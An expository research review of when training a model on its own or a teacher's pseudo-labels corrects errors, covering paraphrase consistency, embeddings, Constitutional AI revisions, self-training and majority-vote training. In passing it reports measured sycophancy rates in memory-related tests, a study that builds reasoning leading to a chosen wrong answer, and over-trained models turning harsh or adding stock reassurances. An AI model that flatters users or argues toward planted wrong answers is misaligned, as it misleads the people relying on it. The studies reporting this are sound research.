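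Word edits work better when the label is coarse. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, classified encyclopedia entries by topic and created neighbors by replacing uninformative words while keeping the keywords. With 140 labeled entries, training a large pretrained model to make consistent predictions on the original and edited versions reduced its error from 1.68 to 1.09 percent.

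Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, looked for edits that do change the label. They gave each of 2,500 IMDb reviews to two crowd workers, who had to reverse its sentiment, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One edit changed the description of a scene from "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers inspected all the revisions and rejected about 2 percent because the sentiment had stayed the same or the text was spam.

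Only 60 reviews ended up without an acceptable revision. The other 2,440, or 97.6 percent, each have at least one edit that reverses the label. If neighborhoods included all these edits, μ would be at least 97.6 percent on this sample.

The workers also edited pairs of sentences from SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, a man has glasses in the first sentence and none in the second. Changing the second sentence to "The man wears glasses" makes it follow from the first instead of contradicting it.

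Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, found such edits for ten datasets. Experts, in most cases the people who had built the dataset, made small changes to test examples that usually changed the right answer. For example, when a question asked which of two events came first, they swapped the dates in the passage. Gardner and colleagues call the edited versions of an example its contrast set. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes on average.

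Neither study shows how often a random edit changes the label, because people searched for edits that would. But μ is defined by the worst case, so one such edit is enough for an example to count toward it. Excluding these edits is hard because a program would have to recognize which words matter to the label. Gardner and colleagues similarly argue that a program that can reliably edit an example into another class usually has to be able to do the task already.

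### Changing the label or only the model's answer

A contrast set is nearly the opposite of a set of adversarial examples, which change the model's answer but not the true label. In the theory, an edit contributes to μ if it changes the true label, and to a student's consistency loss R(G) if it changes that student's answer, whether or not the true label also changes.

A consistency penalty applies equally to edits that preserve the true label and edits that change it, so it pushes the student to keep its answer even when the label has changed. On the film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues, a student that gave the same answer before and after every label-changing edit would average exactly 50 percent accuracy across originals and revisions.

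A linear classifier trained on about 1,700 original reviews came fairly close to this, with 80.0 percent accuracy on originals and 51.0 percent on revisions. BERT, a pretrained language model, reached 87.4 and 82.2 percent. Adding the revised reviews with their new labels to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to 88.5 percent on originals and 95.1 percent on revisions. Training on those labels made the model respond to the decisive words, while a consistency penalty on the same pairs would have discouraged this.

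Gardner and colleagues found that a BERT model's accuracy on IMDb fell from 93.8 percent on the original reviews to 84.2 percent on the edited ones. The model got both versions right in 77.8 percent of cases. People scored almost the same on both, 94.3 percent on the originals and 93.9 percent on the edited reviews, so the edits hadn't made the reviews much harder for people to judge. On DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic and sorting, another model's score fell from 79.9 on the original examples to 54.2 on the edited ones.

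### Back-translation for consistency training

Back-translation paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back. Xie and colleagues back-translated English reviews through French. They trained a classifier on a few labeled reviews and added a penalty when its predictions for an original review and the back-translated version differed.

With 20 labeled IMDb reviews, the penalty reduced the error of a large BERT model from 11.72 to 4.78 percent. For a BERT model that had already trained on unlabeled reviews, the penalty reduced the error from 6.50 to 4.20 percent. The large BERT model trained on all 25,000 labels had an error of 4.51 percent.

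The type of alteration also mattered. On a five-star rating task with 2,500 labeled reviews, a network without pretraining had an error of 50.80 percent. Training it to make consistent predictions on reviews and copies with some words replaced at random reduced the error to 43.38 percent. Using back-translations as the copies reduced it to 41.35 percent.

The results are historical, but they show that consistency under paraphrasing can help a lot when the label is sentiment. They say less about why it helps. Xie and colleagues assume in their analysis that an alteration never changes the true label, so μ is 0. They link each text to its alterations, and, as in Blum and Mitchell's graph, one labeled text determines the label of its whole connected component. If component i has probability Pᵢ and there are m labeled texts, the chance that a new text lies in a component without a labeled one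 is

Σᵢ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)^m.

With ten equal components, 20 labels would leave 12 percent of reviews undetermined. But if paraphrases link only reviews that mean the same thing, there are far more components. With a million equal ones, 20 labels would leave more than 99.99 percent of reviews undetermined, yet the experiments achieved errors of about 5 percent. So either back-translation links reviews with quite different meanings, or the network treats unlinked reviews alike because of what it learned in other ways. The second seems more likely to explain most of the result, given how much pretraining reduced the error.

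The researchers could adjust the width of the neighborhood by changing the translation model's temperature, which controls how often the model samples less likely words. At a temperature of 0, the paraphrases were valid but identical to one another. At 1, they were very diverse but barely readable. Temperatures from 0.7 to 0.9 worked best.

### How often paraphrases change a model's answer

A consistent student should give the same answer however a question is worded. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Question, Different Answers* with 13 language models on two sets of factual questions and two of math problems. They used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase the questions, then discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for equivalent meaning. They also removed randomness from the models' answers, so that only the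 wording could change them.

For the factual questions, they graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers count as the same result. The table shows their figures for GPT-4.1.

| Questions | Sets of wordings with at least two different results | Original result differs from the majority result | Change in accuracy if the majority decides |
|---|---|---|---|
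| SimpleQA (facts) | 29.7% | 13.9% | +0.1 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 21.0% | 9.1% | −1.2 points |
| GSM8K (school math) | 15.1% | 3.1% | −0.4 points |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 7.7% | 4.9% | −3.5 points |

The first column of figures estimates R(G), since it counts a question if any of the tested paraphrases changes the result. In the earlier example with c = 5 and a teacher error of 10 percent, Wei and colleagues' theorem guaranteed an improvement only if R(G) was below 2 percent. GPT-4.1's figures are far above that on all four sets, and testing more paraphrases could only raise them. However, the theorem applies to a student trained to be consistent, and these models were not trained to be consistent on the paraphrases.

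Some of the changes may also be correct responses to paraphrases that altered the question. Annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92 to 98 percent of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset. If each question had five paraphrases, and each paraphrase had an independent 2 percent chance of changing the meaning, almost 10 percent of questions would have at least one paraphrase with a different meaning. Faghih and colleagues repeated the validation with several stricter judges and reached the same conclusions.

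Larger models were more stable. Among the Qwen 3 models, the share of GSM8K questions with at least two different results fell from 47.6 percent for the smallest to 16.5 percent for the largest. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be more stable.

The last column of the table is relevant to expansion. If paraphrases link only different wordings of the same question, each question forms its own subpopulation, as in the theory of Cai and colleagues. A student that gives every wording the same answer then adopts the teacher's most frequent answer to that question. This corrects the teacher's mistakes on some wordings only if its most frequent answer is right.

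Faghih and colleagues found that models often answered at least one paraphrase correctly after getting the original question wrong, which means many mistakes have correctly labeled neighbors. But taking the majority answer hardly improved accuracy, with changes ranging from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 3.8 across all models and question sets. The majority replaced roughly as many correct answers as it fixed mistakes, or more. For these questions, the neighborhoods contain correct answers, but too few for consistency alone to improve accuracy reliably.

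### How often paraphrases change the meaning

How often paraphrasing changes meaning depends on the texts and on how strictly researchers filter the paraphrases. In *SPENCE* (2026), people compared 300 machine-generated paraphrases of database questions with the originals and judged more than 85 percent equivalent. Paraphrases with a very different sentence structure from the original kept its meaning about as often as those with a similar structure. This small study suggests that a neighborhood can sometimes widen without crossing more class boundaries.

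Stricter filtering leaves a smaller share of rewordings that change the meaning. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), annotators checked 1,072 pairs of reworded questions that had passed an automatic test of equivalence. They agreed with the test on 96.9 to 98.0 percent of the pairs, which implies that about 2 to 3 percent still differed in meaning.

Longer texts offer more opportunities for an error. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), GPT-5.1 compared paraphrases of models' written reasoning with the originals, using 100 samples from each subject. It judged 98 percent equivalent in science, 93 percent in math and 92 percent in logic, though a model's judgment is weaker evidence than a careful human check.

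For c = 5 and a teacher error of 10 percent, the break-even value of μ is 2 percent. Comparing these rates with that value is only illustrative, because nobody has measured c for these texts. The lowest rates would just reach the break-even value, leaving no guaranteed improvement, and the rates for math and logic would be three to four times the break-even value.

A rate per paraphrase also differs from μ, which counts an example if any permitted paraphrase changes its true label. If each question has ten paraphrases and each independently has a 2 percent chance of changing the label, μ is about 18 percent. Keeping μ below 2 percent would require a rate of about 0.2 percent per paraphrase. If a 60-step proof has only one paraphrase, and rewriting each step carries an independent risk of breaking it, that risk has to be below about one in 3,000 to meet the same 2 percent limit.

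Two things make the requirement less severe. A paraphrase can change the meaning without changing the true label, for example by making a negative review slightly harsher. And Lang and colleagues' average-case version of the theory allows a few bad paraphrases per question if robust expansion holds.

Researchers can also restrict the paraphrases. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a check that accepts a paraphrased math problem only if it contains the same numbers as the original. This check would catch a changed dose but miss a deleted "not" or two swapped doses. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which covers nearly 54,000 benchmark questions, the researchers told the paraphrasing model to preserve the meaning and avoid negations. Such rules also exclude harmless paraphrases, which removes some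 of the links that expansion needs.

### Closeness in an embedding space

Embeddings can link texts that paraphrasing would not. "I walked out after an hour" and "We left before the end" may have similar vectors even if they describe different films, so a correct label on one review can help correct a mistake on the other.

Some students are also automatically consistent over this neighborhood. If a linear classifier computes the score w·φ(x) + b from the vector φ(x), the scores of two texts within distance r differ by at most ‖w‖r. The classifier can therefore give them different labels only if both scores are within ‖w‖r of zero. This may help explain why the SentenceBERT student corrected film-review labels without a consistency penalty, although Lang and colleagues measured expansion between paraphrases rather than between nearby vectors.

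Separation fails when texts with opposite meanings have similar vectors. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about funding that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Negating the sentence gives 0.98, so any similarity threshold low enough to include the harmless rewording also includes the negation.

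Such examples can exaggerate how badly embeddings represent negation. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that people usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two but restate it by replacing most of the words. In its data, a reversal and its original shared about 72 percent of their combined vocabulary, while a faithful restatement and its original shared about 6 percent. A test that compares reversals with restatements therefore also measures word overlap.

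This matters for judging what embeddings represent, but it doesn't make the neighborhood preserve correctness. If ordinary reversals are closer than ordinary restatements, any radius large enough to include the restatements also includes the reversals. Shrinking the radius excludes the restatements first, which weakens expansion without restoring separation.

### Answers with the same final result

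Two answers to a math problem can count as neighbors if they reach the same final result, even if their reasoning differs. If the true label depends only on whether that result is correct, separation is perfect, because neighbors are always both right or both wrong.

Expansion is possible, but only among solutions with the same result. Suppose the correct result is 18, and ten solutions reach 36. If the teacher rejects seven of them and accepts three, a consistent student can correct the three mistakes by following the majority. If the teacher accepts all ten, none of the mistakes has a correctly labeled neighbor. Solutions that reach 18 don't help, because they aren't neighbors of those that reach 36.

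Varied reasoning also doesn't guarantee that the shared result is right. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) is about deliberately generating different lines of reasoning that lead to one chosen wrong answer. One of them contains a correct derivation of 18, followed by a rejection of that answer and the false claim that 12 × 3 ÷ 2 is 36. It is very close to a correct solution when distance is measured in word edits, but if neighbors are solutions with the same final answer, all of its neighbors are wrong.

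The neighborhood also loses its perfect separation if the label requires valid reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that sets up a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and in the next line gives the correct value, 73. This solution has the same final answer as a valid one but would be labeled incorrect.

How often this matters depends on how strict the label is. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 solutions with a reasoning error but a correct answer. In eight, the error occurred in an exploratory attempt or the model repaired it before concluding. Seven had errors in supplementary claims, and another seven had calculation errors that didn't affect the requested conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for their answer, so two of the 24 are wrong if the label requires such an argument, and all of them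 are wrong if it requires every step to be correct.

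## How would the theory apply to a model fine-tuned on its own revisions?

A model fine-tuned on its own revisions trains on whole answers. The procedure doesn't define a label for them, whereas a film review has one label and a school math problem has one final result. To apply any theorem, we have to choose what counts as an example, a label and a neighbor, and this choice affects which theorems hold.

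### The revision stage of Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained a language model on revised answers. They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without having people label harmful answers. They started from a model trained only on human ratings of helpfulness, which often complied with harmful requests.

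They gave this model 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote about 42,000 of them, and a language model wrote the rest. The helpful model answered each prompt, then criticized and rewrote its answer four times, each time following a written principle chosen at random from a list of 16. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds. To keep the new model helpful, they added the helpful model's ordinary answers to 135,296 other prompts. The training data contained the original prompts and the revised answers, but not the principles or critiques.

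Crowdworkers then compared the models in conversation. The fine-tuned model was more harmless than the helpful model that had written the revisions, but less helpful. It was both more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model. A model trained on human ratings of both qualities outperformed the fine-tuned model on both. A second stage used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a model had learned to rate as less harmful, which made the assistant much more harmless.

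Bai and colleagues also used a model trained on human preferences to score the revisions. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. In the examples the researchers read, the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Even their largest model often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well.

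These comparisons don't measure pseudo-label correction. In the theory, the teacher is the helpful model together with the instructions to criticize and revise. A student that copied every revision without correcting any would still be more harmless than the helpful model answering directly. Detecting correction would require comparing the student's answers with the revised answers to the same prompts.

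Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the same two phases, first self-critique and revision, then reinforcement learning from a model's feedback. The account is older, so it isn't evidence of how Anthropic trains its current models.

### Labeling prompts by the kind of answer they need

One way to apply the theory is to treat each prompt as an example and the kind of answer as its label, such as "help", "decline and explain" or "decline without explaining". The true label is the kind of answer the prompt should get, the pseudo-label is the kind it gets in the revision, and the student's prediction is the kind it gets from the fine-tuned model. Two prompts are neighbors if one rewords the other or if they make very similar requests.

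Suppose a user asks for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi, and the revised answer still contains instructions. If the revisions for most similar requests decline, a consistent student will decline this one too. This is the original theory's mechanism, and all of Wei and colleagues' definitions make sense here. Their Lemma 4.2 applies however the student was trained, but their Theorem 4.3 applies only if training minimizes an objective with a consistency term, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have. Lang and colleagues' theorems fit better because they cover any student that meets their conditions.

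Each prompt must have one right kind of answer, and which kind is right depends on the standard for judging answers. In earlier work at Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more harmless of two answers, which favored evasive refusals. For *Constitutional AI*, they were told to prefer an explanation when both answers were equally harmless. An evasive refusal that was right under the old standard could therefore be wrong under the new one.

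Each prompt also needs a single pseudo-label, but Bai and colleagues produced four revisions per prompt with some randomness. We could use the most common kind among the four as the pseudo-label, and define the student's prediction as its most probable kind. If 80 percent of a prompt's possible revisions are of the right kind, a student that reproduces this mix predicts the right kind, so by this definition it has corrected the other 20 percent without help from any neighboring prompt. But if it samples its answers at random, it still gives the wrong kind 20 percent of the time.

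Separation is hard to achieve near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. For example, changing "my neighbor's wifi" to "my own wifi" turns a request the model should decline into one it should help with. A neighborhood that allows this change has a high μ.

Even if every condition holds, the theorem covers only the kind of answer the model gives, not its content. Two answers to a medical question both count as "help" even if one recommends the wrong dose. A bound of 5 percent would mean that at most 5 percent of prompts get the wrong kind of answer, but the answers to the rest could still contain factual errors.

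### Labeling answers as acceptable or unacceptable

We could cover content by treating a prompt and its answer as one example and labeling it "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The student would then be a critic that judges answers, whereas fine-tuning on revisions produces a generator that writes them.

The training data also lack one of the two labels. Fine-tuning treats every revised answer as a good one, so every pseudo-label is "acceptable", and the error rate among unacceptable answers is 100 percent. Wei and colleagues require that rate to be less than 1/3, and Lang and colleagues less than 1/2, so no correction theorem applies.

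Adding the original answers with the label "unacceptable" can solve this problem. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, 700 original answers and 150 revised answers are bad. Of these 850 bad answers, the 150 revised ones have the wrong label, which is 18 percent. Of the 1,150 good answers, the 300 originals have the wrong label, which is 26 percent. Both rates are below 1/3, so a critic trained with a consistency penalty could satisfy Theorem 4.3. The guarantee would be modest. The 26 percent error rate in the worse class limits c to at most 3.8, so the bound on the critic's error is at best 16 percent, compared with an error of 22.5 percent in the labels.

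A model that can recognize a bad answer may still write one. To benefit from the critic, developers must use it to select or reward the generator's answers. But the bound limits only the critic's average error on the answers it was trained for, and rewarding the generator changes which answers it writes. If the critic wrongly accepts a rare type of answer, the generator may learn to produce that type often. Bai and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained their model too much with reinforcement learning. The model became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most of its answers to provocative prompts.

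### Treating the whole answer as the label

Treating the entire revised text as the label matches actual fine-tuning most closely. The number of labels is then enormous but finite, because there are finitely many texts up to a given length. However, the theory requires each example to have exactly one true label, and two polite refusals with different wording can both be right.

The proofs depend on each input having only one correct answer. Wei and colleagues count every disagreement with a correct pseudo-label as an error. If many answers are acceptable, a student can write something different from the revision without making an error.

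Measuring disagreement by exact wording also makes the bounds useless. Suppose a revised answer has 100 words and the student has a 95 percent chance of matching each one. The student reproduces the whole answer with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent, so it disagrees with the pseudo-label 99.4 percent of the time. With c = 5 and a teacher error of 10 percent, Lemma 4.2 gives an upper bound on the student's error of at least 139 percent. Predicting one word at a time doesn't produce a unique true label either, because several next words are usually acceptable.

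Grouping equivalent answers does restore it. But each group is then a kind of answer or a final result, so the guarantee again covers only that kind or result. No theorem in this family directly guarantees that a free-form answer is correct.

### Differences in how the student trains

Even if we treat prompts as examples and kinds of answer as labels, fine-tuning on revisions differs from the training that Wei and colleagues analyze because it has no consistency term. If the student is consistent, it must be for some other reason, such as its pretraining.

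The teacher and student also have a common origin, since both the helpful model and the student in *Constitutional AI* came from pretrained models. The theorems allow this. But if pretraining left a false association that led the teacher to a wrong revision, the student probably has it too and can easily fit that revision. The student will also tend to make the same mistake on neighboring prompts, which doesn't increase its training loss if the teacher was wrong there as well.

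The revision instructions create another difference, because they give the teacher information that the student never sees. In *Constitutional AI*, this information is a general principle and a critique, so the student can learn to act as if it had them. But if a teacher revised with the help of a document that contains the answer, the student might be unable to work out the answer from the prompt alone. The proof of Theorem 4.3 compares the trained student with a perfectly accurate one, which doesn't help if no available student can be accurate.

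Choosing the principle at random may help. A revision based on a principle about racism may leave in dangerous medical advice that a revision based on another principle would remove. Because this failure depends on which principle was chosen, the revisions for similar prompts are likely to be right.

### Scattered and systematic mistakes

Suppose a model revises its answers to five paraphrases of a question, and each revision has an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong. All five are wrong with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, and at least three are right 94.2 percent of the time. A student that answers every paraphrase with the teacher's most common answer is therefore wrong at most 5.8 percent of the time.

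If the model has instead learned something false about the subject, the chance that all five revised answers are wrong may be close to 1.

The teacher's average error doesn't distinguish these cases. Suppose the model gets every wording of 15 percent of the questions wrong, and errs independently on each wording of the rest with probability 5.9 percent. Its overall error is again 20 percent, but the same student has an error of about 15.2 percent instead of 5.8 percent. Almost all the student's errors are on questions for which it has no correctly labeled neighbor.

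A wider neighborhood might supply one, but, as with the medicine doses, it could also link prompts that need different answers.

Developers can also make scattered mistakes systematic when they build the training data. To make a student consistent, they might revise one answer and attach it to five paraphrases of the prompt. In the first example, that answer is wrong 20 percent of the time, and whenever it is wrong, all five prompts get the wrong label. Revising the answer to each paraphrase separately keeps the correct labels that could outweigh a mistake.

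### Which kind of mistake is more common?

Most of the available evidence concerns models' direct answers, not their revisions. Faghih and colleagues' results on factual questions set a lower limit on how many failures persist across paraphrases. GPT-4.1 failed to answer 61.7 percent of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording, but its result varied between wordings for only 29.7 percent. So at least 32 percent of all questions, more than half of its failures, got no correct answer in any tested wording. On TruthfulQA, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 11 percent of failures. It gives no useful limit for the math problems, where the model's results varied between wordings more often than it failed.

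*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that paraphrasing science questions turned some of two small models' right answers wrong and some of their wrong answers right. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. This shows that some mistakes depend on wording, but it doesn't show what share of them do.

A stable failure rate also may not show whether the same samples failed each time. *PersistBench* (2026) tests failures connected with a model's long-term memory, including sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 50 samples, GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate was 52 percent both before and after paraphrasing. That is 26 failures each time, but as few as two samples could have failed both times. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 100 percent both times, so it failed on the same samples.

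Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 more answers to the same question and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all the samples had the same meaning as the original answer. As models in the Qwen and Llama families became larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of the total. Resampling is a weaker test for systematic errors than paraphrasing, because rewording the question might still have changed the answer.

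Their results also suggest that self-critique works worst on these mistakes. One method they tested asks the model whether its own answer is true. They scored how well this separates wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across four models and two datasets, the scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.85 for inconsistent errors, but only from 0.53 to 0.75 for self-consistent ones. Revision that depends on the model noticing its error is therefore least likely to help when the error is systematic.

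Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. In a second dataset with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on their errors, and so did more accurate models. This is evidence that particular questions tend to lead models to particular mistakes, although it doesn't show whether those mistakes persist when the questions are paraphrased.

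Tan and colleagues found much less overlap between two models. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The two findings are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues included those that the larger Llama model answered correctly. Tan and colleagues also required the same mistake in every sample, and their models wrote answers freely instead of choosing from a few options. A different model can therefore catch many systematic mistakes, but its agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right.

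Given these results, we can't safely assume that revision errors in factual content are scattered. We know less about errors in what kind of answer the model gives. The first revisions in *Constitutional AI* removed most harmful content, but Bai and colleagues didn't report whether the remaining failures clustered around particular subjects.

### A test of the theory on revised answers

The following test, adapted from the film-review experiment of Lang and colleagues, is one way to find out. It uses prompts as examples and the kind of answer as the label.

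Researchers would set aside 2,000 prompts that the student won't train on, including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and have the teacher revise one answer to each. Without seeing the model's critique, people would decide which kind of answer each prompt needs and which kind the revision gives. They should grade all the revisions, not just suspicious ones, because applying the theorem requires knowing which labels are right as well as which are wrong. A language model shouldn't do the grading alone. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimate the accuracy of less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because they accept mistakes that they also make.

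If 15 percent of the revisions are wrong, there are 300 mistakes. The researchers would generate ten neighbors for each of these prompts and for each of 300 prompts with correct revisions, or 6,000 in total. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* describes a set of about 265,000 machine-generated paraphrases, so 6,000 is small by current standards. People would discard the neighbors that need a different kind of answer and count them as a rough check on separation. The teacher would then answer and revise separately for each remaining neighbor.

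Lang and colleagues could force a neighbor to have the right pseudo-label by inserting "horrible" or "incredible", but no such word guarantees a correct revision. If researchers generated neighbors until one had a correct revision, nearly every mistake would appear to have a good neighbor. They should instead keep a random sample of neighbors and report the share with correct revisions.

**Quantities to estimate.** The tighter theorem of Lang and colleagues, Theorem B.1, needs four quantities for each class:

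1. The teacher's error e, which is the share of revisions that give the wrong kind of answer.
2. The relative expansion ρ from correct revisions to wrong ones, estimated as for the film reviews but with the random sample of neighbors in place of targeted rewrites.
3. The student's disagreement D with the revisions on the prompts set aside.
4. The student's inconsistency R, which is the share of prompts where too many neighbors get a different kind of answer from the student.

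If the student may disagree with a few neighbors, the researchers have to use robust expansion for ρ.

Suppose e is 15 percent, ρ is 0.7, D is 14 percent and R is 4 percent. The theorem then bounds the student's error at about 10 percent. To make this bound a real prediction, which the bound for the film reviews was not, the researchers should estimate ρ with several other students and then measure a new student's error on new prompts.

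Grading the revisions and the student's answers would take about 16,000 judgments. This is feasible, since Bai and colleagues collected about 18,400 comparisons for their main evaluation. Like the film-review experiment, this test could find sets that don't expand but couldn't prove that every relevant set expands.

The theorem is a mathematical result, so experiments can count only against its assumptions or its value as an explanation. If the predicted bound is 10 percent and the student's error is 14 percent, a gap too large for sampling error to explain, then the estimates have missed a set that doesn't expand or some inconsistency, and they can't justify training on revisions. If ρ is close to 0 and the student corrects nothing, the result doesn't contradict the theory, but the theory doesn't support this kind of training.

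It would count against the explanation if the student corrected mistakes equally often whether or not they had correctly revised neighbors. Mistakes with many correct neighbors may be easier to correct, though, so an experiment should control where the mistakes occur. The researchers could take 200 groups of ten similar requests, all with correct revisions, and replace 300 of the 2,000 revisions with answers of the wrong kind. They would train one student with every revision replaced in 30 groups, and another with one revision replaced in half of the groups and two in the other half.

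Both students would train on labels with a 15 percent error rate, but only the second would have correct labels near every mistake. The theory predicts that the second student will correct many more of these mistakes on new wordings of the same requests. If both students correct about the same share, correctly labeled neighbors do not cause the correction.

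## What happens when language models are trained on their own outputs?

The proposed experiment with groups of similar requests would vary whether wrong pseudo-labels have correct ones nearby. *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation* (He, Gu et al., 2019) instead varied the pressure toward consistency, by adding and removing noise while a translation model trained on its own translations.

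### Noise and smoothness in translation

They trained a teacher on 100,000 English sentences with human German translations, then had it translate another 3.8 million English sentences. The student trained first on these machine translations alone and then on the 100,000 human translations. They scored both models by BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference.

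A student that starts with the teacher's weights should gain nothing from the first stage. It already fits translations sampled from the teacher as well as it can, so the average gradient is zero. But this argument doesn't hold with two common practices, beam search and dropout. Beam search looks for a high-probability translation instead of sampling one at random. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, so the student has to produce the same translation from many disturbed versions of its internal state.

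The table shows BLEU after one round for students that started from the teacher's weights. The teacher's score was 15.6.

| First stage of training | After machine translations only | After human translations too |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, no dropout | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| Beam search, no dropout | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| Beam search, dropout | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Beam search, dropout, altered inputs | 16.6 | 19.3 |

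With neither practice, the student stayed at the teacher's level after the first stage, as expected from the argument. Dropout accounted for most of the gain in the third row. For the last row, the researchers also deleted, masked and reordered words in the English sentences. Paraphrasing the sentences by back-translation worked about as well. After three rounds with altered inputs, the student scored more than 6 points higher than the teacher.

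This supports the idea that a student needs pressure toward consistency to move away from its teacher. But altering the inputs added only 0.1 points before the student trained on human translations, so most of the benefit of altering them didn't come from correcting pseudo-labels alone. Expansion also doesn't explain what happened when the researchers altered the original 100,000 sentences and used the human translations as targets in the first stage. The final score was 11.3, compared with 16.0 when they used the model's own translations. The researchers suggest that the model's translations are simpler and therefore easier to learn.

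The method also helped with summarization. With 100,000 labeled examples, it raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, from 30.4 to 34.1. With 3.8 million, the gain was only 0.7 points.

He et al. measured smoothness over neighbors only on a toy task, adding two integers from 0 to 99. They trained a teacher on 250 sums and had it label 4,000 more. For each pair of integers, they calculated the standard deviation of the model's answers over the 3 × 3 block of pairs around it. The average fell from 9.1 for the teacher to 8.2 after self-training, and to 7.3 when the student also saw the two integers in swapped order. The average test error after fine-tuning on true labels, measured as the distance from the correct sum, fell from 7.6 for the teacher to 6.2 and 4.5 for the two students.

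Neither swapped pairs nor adjacent pairs meet the conditions of Wei and colleagues' theorem. Swapping the integers never changes the sum, so separation is perfect, but each pair has only its mirror image as a neighbor, so adding neighbors can at most double a set of mistakes. Adjacent pairs provide more neighbors, but most of these have a different correct sum. Even a perfect model would have an average deviation of about 1.2 on this measure. Smoothing helps here because the score gives credit for close answers.

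The researchers also mapped the errors and found that some large errors surrounded by small ones shrank, which is the correction the theory describes, while some answers became worse because their neighbors were wrong. The researchers concluded that smoothing alone doesn't guarantee an improvement before the student trains on true labels.

### Training on the most common answer

Researchers can also create a pseudo-label for a math problem by having a model solve it many times and taking the most common final answer.

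In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned PaLM-540B, a Google language model, on its own solutions. They sampled 32 solutions to each training question and kept those that reached the most common answer. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 56.5 percent of GSM8K test questions correctly with one solution each and 74.4 percent by majority vote. After fine-tuning, it answered 82.1 percent correctly by majority vote.

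Huang and colleagues found that, on the GSM8K training questions, the majority answer was more often right when more of the samples agreed on it. Wrong majority answers therefore tended to have fewer supporting solutions and so to contribute fewer training examples. They didn't compare the model's answers across neighboring questions.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The method samples 64 answers to a question, takes the most common one as the label, and gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. The labels change as the model changes. The model was trained on the test questions, without the true answers.

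Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. Across these three benchmarks and AMC, it gained an average of 23.8 points, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 8.2. The method's gains therefore depend heavily on what the model can already do.

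### Agreement within a prompt and between prompts

Majority training rewards agreement among samples for one prompt, while the theory concerns agreement between neighboring prompts. Let p(a|x) be the probability that the model gives final answer a to prompt x. Two samples for x agree with probability

Σₐ p(a|x)²,

while a sample for x and a sample for its neighbor x′ agree with probability

Σₐ p(a|x) · p(a|x′).

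Suppose the model always answers 36 to one wording of a problem and always 18 to a paraphrase. Its samples for each wording always agree, so both wordings earn the full majority reward, but the theory counts the model as inconsistent on both because its answer changes with the wording. Now suppose the model answers 18 with probability 60 percent and 36 with probability 40 percent for either wording. Two samples for one prompt agree only 52 percent of the time, but if we treat the most common answer as the model's prediction, the model is consistent, because that answer is 18 for both wordings.

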